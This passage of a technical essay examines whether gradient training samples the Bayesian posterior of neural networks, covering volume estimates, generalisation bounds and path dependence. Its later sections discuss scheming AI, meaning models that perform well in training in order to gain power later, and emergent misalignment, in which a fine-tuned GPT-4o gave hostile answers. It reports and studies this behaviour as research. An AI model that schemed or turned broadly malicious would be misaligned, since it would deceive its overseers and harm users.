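The number of weight settings with no training errors peaked sharply at one test accuracy. A random sample of these settings would almost certainly land near the peak, so Pakman and colleagues used the accuracy at the peak as the accuracy of random sampling. They compared it with the accuracy of networks trained by a version of SGD adapted to binary weights. Each cell below gives the test accuracy of random sampling followed by that of SGD, in per cent.

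| Dataset and network | n = 30 | n = 300 | n = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 75.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.8 |

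SGD's average advantage was 23 percentage points with 30 examples, 10 with 300 and 8.5 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that the typical solution approaches the trained one as the training set grows. The peaks also became narrower with more data, so random solutions differed less.

Nearly all of the decline in SGD's advantage came between 30 and 300 training examples. From 300 to 600, the advantage grew slightly in three of the six rows, and at 600 it was still between 7 and 12 points. The gap might close on larger training sets, but these results don't show that it does.

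Measuring the advantage in percentage points also favours the conclusion, because differences tend to shrink as both accuracies rise. Comparing the number of errors can give a different result. Pakman and colleagues also trained with full-batch gradient descent, which was more accurate than SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons. On MNIST with the base network, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples, 2.0 times as many with 300, and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio was higher at 600 examples than at 30 for all three networks on MNIST, and lower for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

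The size of the gap also depends on how well the optimiser works, as it did in Chiang and colleagues' experiments. With 600 MNIST examples and the base network, the gap was 6.7 points for SGD and 13.5 for full-batch gradient descent. Binary weights are awkward to train by gradients, and Pakman and colleagues caution that their networks differ from ordinary ones with continuous weights.

Unlike Peleg and Hein, they found that random sampling did better with the wider network in five of six comparisons, even though that network had only twice as many hidden neurons. The results for depth were mixed. Pakman and colleagues attributed these disagreements to the choice of networks and datasets.

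They also question whether volume explains anything by itself. Whether a solution generalises depends on the test data, so it cannot follow from the training set and the architecture alone that good solutions have a large volume. They prefer to treat that large volume as a consequence of the prior's bias towards simple functions, which we can define before choosing a target.

### Sampling the posterior of a finite network

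Markov chain Monte Carlo methods can sample the posterior of a finite network with continuous weights. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, for example, treats the weights as the position of a moving particle. It gives the particle a random push, follows its path under the gradient of the log posterior, and accepts or rejects the new position by a rule that makes the distribution of samples converge to the posterior. However, a chain may take far too long to move between distant solutions.

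According to Mingard and colleagues, Wenzel and colleagues (2020) used Monte Carlo methods on finite networks and found larger differences between Bayesian and SGD-trained networks than studies based on Gaussian processes did. The close agreement at infinite width may therefore not hold for networks of ordinary size.

This kind of sampling also makes it possible to change the temperature of the posterior. Let L(w) be the total training loss, read as the negative log probability of the labels, and let the prior on the weights be Gaussian with variance σ². At temperature T, the density of a weight setting w is proportional to

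exp(−[L(w) + ‖w‖²/(2σ²)] / T).

Bayes' rule corresponds to T = 1. As T falls towards 0, the distribution concentrates on the weights that minimise the expression in square brackets. This expression is the objective of ordinary training with L2 regularisation, so lowering T turns sampling into optimisation. The cold-posterior effect occurs when a temperature T below 1 gives better predictions than Bayes' rule.

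A cold-posterior effect would count against the idea that trained networks generalise because they are fair samples from the posterior. It would mean that networks do better when low loss and small weights are favoured more strongly than under Bayes' rule. But the effect could also arise because the model assumes the wrong label probabilities. If the model assumes more label noise than the data contain, each example counts for too little, and a temperature of 1/4 makes each example count four times.

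The posterior in Vaintrob and Hänni's mean-field theorem also differs from T = 1 in this sense, because the factor N on the training error lowers the likelihood's temperature as the network widens. Without that factor, the network would not learn at large width. Whether a Bayesian network learns features can therefore depend on the temperature, which an experiment at a single temperature would not show.

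### Why exact Bayesian sampling is unlikely

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, use the term "strong volume hypothesis" for the claim that training samples from the Bayesian posterior. They think it is probably false for real networks. Gradient descent with suitable added noise would sample correctly, but only after an unrealistically long time. Ordinary SGD has the further problem that it does not distribute networks correctly even around a single solution.

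They show this with the bowl-shaped loss ½h₁w₁² + ½h₂w₂², where the curvatures are h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 10. Both weights start as standard Gaussians. After training for a time t with very small steps, a weight with curvature h has variance e^(−2ht). At t = 1, the variance is 0.14 in the shallow direction and 2 × 10⁻⁹ in the steep one.

In a posterior that gives the loss a weight β, the variance of each weight is 1/(1 + βh). If we choose β so that the variance in the shallow direction is again 0.14, the variance in the steep direction is 0.015, about seven million times its value after training. No choice of β matches both variances, so the trained weights do not follow any posterior of this form.

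It is less clear whether this changes the learned function. If some directions are completely flat and training continues until the loss reaches zero, both methods fix the weights in the curved directions and leave the flat ones as they were at the start, so the two distributions are the same. This is why training only the last layer of a very wide network samples exactly from the posterior. The mismatch matters when training stops early or when the curvature changes as the weights move.

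Scherlis and Belrose think it more realistic to claim only that the probability of SGD ending up in a low-loss region is proportional to the volume of the neighbourhood around it. This could hold even if SGD distributed networks differently within a region than random sampling would. They suggest that this could also explain why Adam and similar methods often generalise worse than SGD. These methods adjust the step size for each weight, which may partly cancel the advantage simple functions get from occupying more volume.

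To look for evidence, they estimated the volume around trained networks by measuring how far the weights can move in random directions before the network's outputs change noticeably. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated that a random draw has about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing in this neighbourhood. They also trained an image network with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, and a "poisoned" version that was also trained to do badly on a separate set of images. By the end of training, the poisoned network generalised worse and had the smaller volume.

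This fits the volume hypothesis but is not a strong test of it. The poisoned network was trained on a different objective, so the result does not show how often ordinary SGD would reach each solution. Scherlis and Belrose also say they do not know how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment would compare how often SGD reaches each solution with that solution's volume in the same finite network. Scherlis and Belrose propose measuring the set of initial weights from which training leads to a given behaviour. The training Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the final weights with respect to the initial ones, could make this measurement possible, because its determinant gives the factor by which training expands or shrinks a small region of weight space. The basin version of the hypothesis predicts that the probability of starting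 in this set is proportional to the volume of the final neighbourhood, with the same constant for all solutions.

For large networks, any exact function is too improbable for its frequency to be counted in random samples. Researchers could instead choose training data that two different rules fit equally well, train thousands of networks, and record which rule each one follows on new inputs. A Monte Carlo estimate of the volume of parameter space for each rule would give the odds expected from random sampling. If the volumes were 100 to 1 but SGD produced the two rules equally often, the optimiser would have shifted the odds by a factor of 100.

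Such a test would need continuous weights, a well-tuned optimiser and training sets much larger than 600 examples. It should include a task that kernels cannot learn efficiently, since the two methods may agree at large width only because neither changes the features. It should also compare SGD with the majority vote of the sampled networks, to check whether any advantage of SGD comes from favouring better functions or just from choosing one near the middle of the sample.

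Xiao and Pennington (2022), in *Synergy and Symmetry in Deep Learning*, argue that the data, the architecture and the training method have to be studied together, because the prior at initialisation is a poor guide to what optimisation will do. For example, a convolutional network without pooling can imitate pooling by giving every position in the image the same output weight. Random weights almost never have this pattern, but gradient descent might move towards it if it helps fit the images. The balance between prior and optimiser could therefore vary with the network and the data, so studying one architecture would not be enough.

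## What the Bayesian reading can predict about a trained network

In a Bayesian forecast, a trained network is a random draw from the posterior. Gradient training matches the posterior only roughly. Predictions of test error can be accurate even when the mismatch is large, but predictions about inputs unlike the training data need a very close match. Those predictions matter most in arguments about whether a well-behaved AI system will stay that way.

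### Test error from the chance of fitting the data

The marginal likelihood P(S), the chance that a random network fits the whole training set S, gives an estimate of test error. By the argument used earlier for guess and check, networks that fit n random examples despite an error rate of ε or more make up, on average over training sets, at most e^(−εn) of the prior. If P(S) is much larger than that, most of the networks that fit must have a lower error rate. The two quantities are equal at ε = −ln P(S)/n, which gives the simple form of the bound:

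error ≲ −ln P(S)/n.

Suppose that one random network in ten billion fits 1,000 training examples, so P(S) = 10⁻¹⁰. Then −ln P(S) is 23.0, and a typical network that fits has an error rate of at most about 2.3%.

The sketch fixes ε in advance, whereas P(S) depends on the data. A theorem by Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, deals with this at a small cost. For labels that some network can fit exactly, it states that

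−ln(1 − ε) < [ln(1/P(S)) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)] / (n − 1).

The bound holds for all but a fraction δ of training sets and, for each of those sets, all but a fraction γ of the networks in the posterior. With δ = γ = 0.05, the bound in the example rises from 2.3% to 3.5%. If the labels are as hard to fit as coin flips, P(S) is 2⁻ⁿ, and the bound approaches 50%, the error rate of guessing, as n grows.

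In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) gave an earlier version that bounded only the average error. To apply it to real training, they assumed that SGD samples close to uniformly from the weights that fit the data. The later theorem requires a weaker assumption because it bounds the error of nearly every network in the posterior.

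The guarantee can tolerate some mismatch between SGD and posterior sampling. Suppose SGD reaches any given set of functions at most M times as often as posterior sampling does. The guarantee then holds for SGD if we replace γ with γ/M, which adds ln M/(n − 1) to the right-hand side. When n = 10,000, even an M of one million adds only 0.14 percentage points. This follows from the theorem, but whether real training has such an M is an empirical question.

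### Why the bound follows learning curves

P(S) also reflects how well the posterior predicted labels as the data came in. Each new example multiplies P(S) by the probability that a network drawn from the current posterior labels it correctly. If that network's error rate is small, the example adds about that error rate to −ln P(S). After n examples, −ln P(S)/n is therefore roughly the average error rate over the learning curve.

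In many experiments, the error of deep networks falls as a power of the training set size n, in proportion to n^(−α) with α between 0 and 1. The average of such a curve up to n is its value at n multiplied by 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.5, for example, an error of 1% after 10,000 examples gives a bound of about 2%. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that, for large n, the bound exceeds the error by a constant factor and so falls at the same rate, provided that the chance of error never comes close to 1 on any input. The factor is exactly 1/(1 − α) only if the chance of error does not vary too much between inputs.

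Valle-Pérez and Louis tested the bound on 19 architectures, from small fully connected networks to large convolutional ones, and on five image datasets reduced to two classes. They trained each network with SGD or Adam until it fit every label. They estimated P(S) using the infinite-width Gaussian process, with a further approximation because the labels were binary.

The slopes of both the measured learning curves and the bound depended mostly on the dataset and only slightly on the architecture. For one fully connected network, the bound reproduced a sudden drop in error on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, between 4,000 and 15,000 examples. It did not match such details for other architectures, and the gap between the bound and the true error varied between architectures. The estimated exponents also differed somewhat from the measured ones, probably because of the approximation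 used for P(S).

The bound also rose and fell with the error when the data or the network changed. When Valle-Pérez and Louis randomised more of the labels, both rose. On 1,000 images of Japanese characters, both were lowest with average pooling, higher with max pooling (which keeps only the largest value of each feature), and highest with no pooling. Among the large convolutional networks, a lower bound usually meant a lower error at 15,000 examples. But the differences were small, so Valle-Pérez and Louis could not tell whether the exceptions came from SGD or from their approximations.

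These results are good evidence for the Bayesian account of ordinary test error, at least on images. They do not explain the effects of width or the optimiser, because the calculation assumes infinite width and exact posterior sampling. Computation time also grows as n³, which limits the method to about 100,000 examples. Anyone who only wants the test error can measure it on held-out data, so the bound is mainly useful for checking the theory.

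### Why this bound is tighter than most

Many earlier bounds are vacuous, meaning that they allow an error of 100%, and Valle-Pérez and Louis note that some even get worse with more data. A common approach compares the prior over weights with a small cloud of weights around the trained network, which misses most of the weights that compute the same function. For example, reordering the 100 neurons of a hidden layer gives 100! equivalent networks, so a bound based on a cloud around just one of them includes an extra ln(100!), or 364 nats. With 10,000 examples, this raises the simple bound by 3.6 percentage points, or by 59 points if the layer has 1,000 neurons.

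Counting functions instead of weights avoids this penalty. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that the relative entropy between posterior and prior is never larger over functions than over weights. The posterior over functions accounts for networks that differ only in the order of their neurons, and for distant solutions that a distribution centred on one network's weights does not cover.

However, a higher marginal likelihood does not always mean a better network. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) accepts that a higher marginal likelihood gives stronger guarantees, but argues that the best bounds in deep learning have only a limited connection to either the marginal likelihood or actual generalisation.

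The learning-curve argument shows how a network with a higher P(S) can also have a higher error rate. Suppose that network A loses 50 nats on its first 100 examples and then has an error rate of 0.1%, while network B loses only 5 nats and then has an error rate of 1%. After 1,000 examples, A makes a tenth as many errors as B, but the simple bound is 5.1% for A and 1.4% for B because P(S) includes the loss from early mistakes that A no longer makes.

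### How much training runs differ

Two networks trained on the same data from different random weights will not compute exactly the same function. At infinite width, the difference comes entirely from the random starting function, whose effect does not vanish on new inputs. Let **a** = **Θ**(z, X) **Θ**(X, X)⁻¹ be the list of weights that kernel regression gives to the training labels when it predicts at z. What remains of the starting function at z then has mean zero and variance

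K(z, z) − 2**a**·**K**(X, z) + **a**·**K**(X, X)**a**.

In the eight-bit example from the background section, with one training input labelled +1, the output for an input one bit away has a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.88. About 22% of runs therefore predict −1 for that input, and 45% do for an input four bits away. Subtracting the initial output would remove all of this variation at infinite width, but some would remain in a finite network because its kernel depends on the random weights.

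In *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks*, Elsharkawy, Hooberman and Kahn (2025) compared these formulas with real networks whose hidden layers had only 30 neurons. Their tasks were MNIST, CIFAR and estimating a particle's energy from simulated detector data. For each training set size, they trained 150 networks that differed only in their initial weights and measured the spread of the test loss relative to its mean.

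The mean loss fell as a power of the training set size n at both finite and infinite width. The relative spread (the standard deviation of the loss divided by its mean) levelled off once n was large enough, and the infinite-width formulas gave the right order of magnitude. If the standard deviation is 5% of the mean loss at one such n, it should stay near 5% as the loss falls. Elsharkawy and colleagues offer only a heuristic explanation, in which the standard deviation and the mean depend on the inverse kernel in the same way. In one case, on CIFAR, the formulas did not predict a sharp rise in the spread between finite networks when the biases had a higher learning rate than the weights.

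Networks with a small spread in test loss can still disagree on individual inputs, because the loss averages over 10,000 test examples and two networks can make the same number of mistakes on different examples. The spread also doesn't measure how much the networks disagree on inputs outside the training and test sets.

Networks with similar test accuracy can differ widely on other inputs. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed. Accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% on the standard test, but from 0% to 66% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor".

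### Behaviour that the training data leave open

Test error bounds assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Even then, a network with an error rate of 2.3% can be wrong on every input of a kind that makes up 2% of the data. If a kind of input never occurs in the data, the bound places no limit on how the network handles it. Measuring the prior on familiar inputs does not help either, because P(S) adds up the probabilities of all functions that give the right training labels, however much they differ on other inputs.

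The prior then decides the outcome, as an exact example shows. Suppose the inputs have eight bits, coded as ±1, and the training set consists of the 128 inputs whose first bit equals the product of the second and third, with that shared value as the label. Two simple rules, copying the first bit and multiplying the second and third, fit the training set perfectly. No test on inputs like those in the training set can tell the rules apart, but they disagree on all of the other 128 inputs.

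For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, the eigenvalues given earlier are 0.0625 for a single bit and 0.0053 for a product of two. The posterior mean blends the two rules in proportion to these eigenvalues, with 92% from "copy" and 8% from "multiply". On the unseen inputs, the output is therefore 0.84 times the first bit on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25 when the kernel is scaled to a prior variance of 1. Fewer than one sampled network in a thousand follows "multiply" on any given unseen input.

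The labels do not favour "copy", so if another architecture gave products of two bits the larger eigenvalue, the same 128 labels would produce the opposite behaviour.

The mismatch between SGD and the posterior also matters much more here. If SGD changed the odds between two rules by a factor of a million relative to the posterior, the test error bound would barely change. Good predictions of test error are therefore weak evidence that a Bayesian forecast will be right about unfamiliar inputs.

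### The dispute over counting arguments

The same problem arises for AI systems that behave well during training. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* examines whether training could produce a "schemer", a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A schemer and an honestly helpful model could behave identically on all the training data.

Carlsmith's counting argument is that a model with almost any ambitious long-term goal could have a reason to perform well in training as part of a scheme, whereas a model that performs well without scheming needs a goal from a much narrower set. He puts more trust in a looser version, in which scheming deserves serious weight simply because there seem to be many ways to be a schemer, unless there is some reason to expect that training won't produce one. Considering other arguments as well, he gives a probability of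 about 25% that standard training methods would produce a schemer, if the system has goals and is sophisticated enough to scheme.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks cannot generalise. Anyone who gave equal weight to all 64 functions that fit the data in the four-bit example would expect the network to do no better than chance. Since networks do generalise, Belrose and Pope concluded that such counts give no evidence about scheming either. They also rejected the idea that a network has a separate slot for its goal, which training could fill with one goal or another without changing the rest of the network.

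Evan Hubinger and other commenters answered that the analogy should count settings of the weights rather than functions. Training searches over weights, or roughly over programs, and many more settings of the weights implement a simple function than a complex one, so counting settings gives the correct prediction that networks generalise. In their view, the failed prediction refutes only the count over functions, and a counting argument about scheming can count weight settings instead.

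This answer makes a counting argument possible again but does not establish its conclusion. For that, we would have to know how much prior probability schemers have compared with models that do not scheme.

### How the answer depends on what is counted

The two rules in the eight-bit example show how far apart the counts can be:

| What is counted | "Copy" compared with "multiply" |
|---|---|
| Functions | 1 to 1 |
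| Programs | 3.5 to 1 for naming the bits, more for the multiplication |
| Weight settings at infinite width, standard scaling | About 10³⁷ to 1 |
| Neurons, with frozen features | A blend of 92% and 8% |

2¹²⁸ functions fit the training labels, and nearly all of them behave like noise on the other inputs. Judging by this count, we would expect AI systems to behave incoherently on anything new, rather than to scheme or be helpful. Mingard and colleagues showed in seven-bit experiments that trained networks do not behave like this.

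Suppose each program of length L bits has a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, and a schemer's program consists of D bits of machinery for scheming followed by a description of its goal. If no goal's description is the beginning of another's, the weights of all the goals add up to at most 1. Schemers as a group therefore have a weight of at most 2⁻ᴰ, even if there are infinitely many suitable goals.

If a helpful model instead needs A bits to specify the intended goal, and the two programs are otherwise the same, the odds in favour of scheming are at most 2^(A−D). With A = 30 and D = 20, schemers could be up to 1,024 times as probable. With A = 20 and D = 30, helpful models would be at least 1,024 times as probable. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure A or D for a real network. The calculation also assumes the separate goal slot that Belrose and Pope reject.

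**The count of weight settings** is the one that matters if SGD roughly follows the posterior. It depends on the architecture and on how the weights scale with width. In the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a 2026 post, one participant doubts that simpler functions generally have more prior weight under the scaling that gives a Gaussian process, and argues that the relevant kind of simplicity is the size of the smallest circuit, not the length of the shortest program. The parity results described earlier support both points. Under mean-field scaling, even small differences become decisive as the width grows. If one behaviour requires 0.01 nats more per neuron than another, it is e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times less probable at a width of 10,000.

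With continuous weights, the count also depends on how precisely the network must fit the data. Scherlis and Belrose describe a result from singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian learning in models where many weight settings compute the same function. Near a solution, the volume of weights whose loss is within c of the minimum shrinks like c^λ, where λ measures the solution's complexity. If two solutions have exponents of 10 and 12, making c 1,000 times smaller multiplies the odds in favour of the first by a million. More data can therefore change the odds between two solutions that fit equally well.

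Commenters on the 2026 post disagree about how much this explains. A defender of the theory expects the posterior probabilities of regions of weight space to largely determine where SGD goes, but agrees that this work has yet to be done. A critic suspects that very wide networks already generalise well before these exponents dominate the comparison. Another commenter notes that the theory shows the prior strongly favours some solutions, but not that those solutions are good.

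The output of a network with frozen features is a mixture, so the network can contain more than one rule. The function "multiply" on its own is about 10³⁷ times less probable than "copy", but the typical sampled network still contains some of it. By analogy, a wide network might mix the computations behind several motives in proportion to how common each computation is among its neurons. This is speculation, because no experiment has identified a motive with a set of random neurons, and large language models change their features during training.

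### Path dependence

All of these forecasts use only the prior and the data, and Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whatever order the examples arrive in. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a 2022 post by Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger, examines whether training has the same property. They define path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of training. If path dependence is low, different runs end at much the same solution, and a general preference such as simplicity may be enough to predict it. If it is high, predicting the solution requires tracking what the network learns first and how that affects what it learns next.

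The following toy network separates dependence on the order of learning from ordinary random variation. It has two weights, u and v, and computes

f(x) = u²x₁ + v²x₂.

The only training example has x₁ = x₂ = 1 and label 1, so every pair of weights with u² + v² = 1 fits it. The example does not determine the output at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, which is u².

Gradient descent with very small steps multiplies u and v by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. If both weights start as independent Gaussians with the same variance, the trained networks are spread evenly around the circle u² + v² = 1, as is the Bayesian posterior. The posterior therefore predicts exactly how often each output occurs at the new input, although individual runs disagree widely. About 20% of runs give an output above 0.9, and another 20% give one below 0.1.

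Suppose u learns first, starting from small weights, and v stays fixed until u has fit the label. No error remains to change v, so the output at the new input is close to 1 in every run. If v learns first, the output is close to 0. The data and the prior are the same in both cases, so the posterior cannot predict the difference. A Bayesian forecast can therefore be accurate despite random variation between runs, but not when the order of learning shifts the output the same way in every run.

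In the kernel regime the order has no such effect. Every training step adds a combination of the same n kernel functions to the network's starting function, and only one combination fits all the labels. Path dependence therefore matters mainly for networks whose features change.

For example, the order in which a model learns things might affect whether it schemes. If it learns to be helpful before it understands that it is in training, it might keep that motive because little error remains to change it. If it understands its training first, scheming might be a simpler way for it to perform well. Both outcomes are possible, and we can't predict either from the prior alone.

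### Evidence from language models

Scherlis and Belrose's volume estimates, described earlier, are among the few such measurements on a language model. The volume around the network shrank during training, as they expected for a measure of complexity.

These measurements are far too coarse to decide between two behaviours. To detect that one behaviour of Pythia 31M has 100 times the volume of another, we would need to know the exponent of each volume to within about one unit in 360 million. Scherlis and Belrose report that the simplest version of their method typically underestimates volumes by millions of orders of magnitude, so they use an improved version.

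Researchers can also train a model on data that fits two behaviours equally well and observe which one it adopts. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The examples were consistent with only writing insecure code and with behaving badly in general. The model often adopted the broader behaviour, giving harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code.

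Soligo, Turner and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that a model can learn narrow misalignment if an extra penalty discourages changes to its behaviour elsewhere. Without the penalty, the model learned broad misalignment, which reached a lower training loss and tolerated random changes to the weights better. This resembles what the volume hypothesis would predict, since a solution that tolerates larger changes to the weights usually occupies more volume.

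However, the explanation came after the result, which surveyed experts had failed to predict. The fine-tuning also started from a model already trained on a huge amount of text, so random initial weights were not the relevant prior. The broad behaviour may have been easy to learn because the model had already learned from that text what a generally malicious character is like. A useful Bayesian forecast for such a model would need a prior that reflects its earlier training, and the infinite-width formulas give no way to calculate one.
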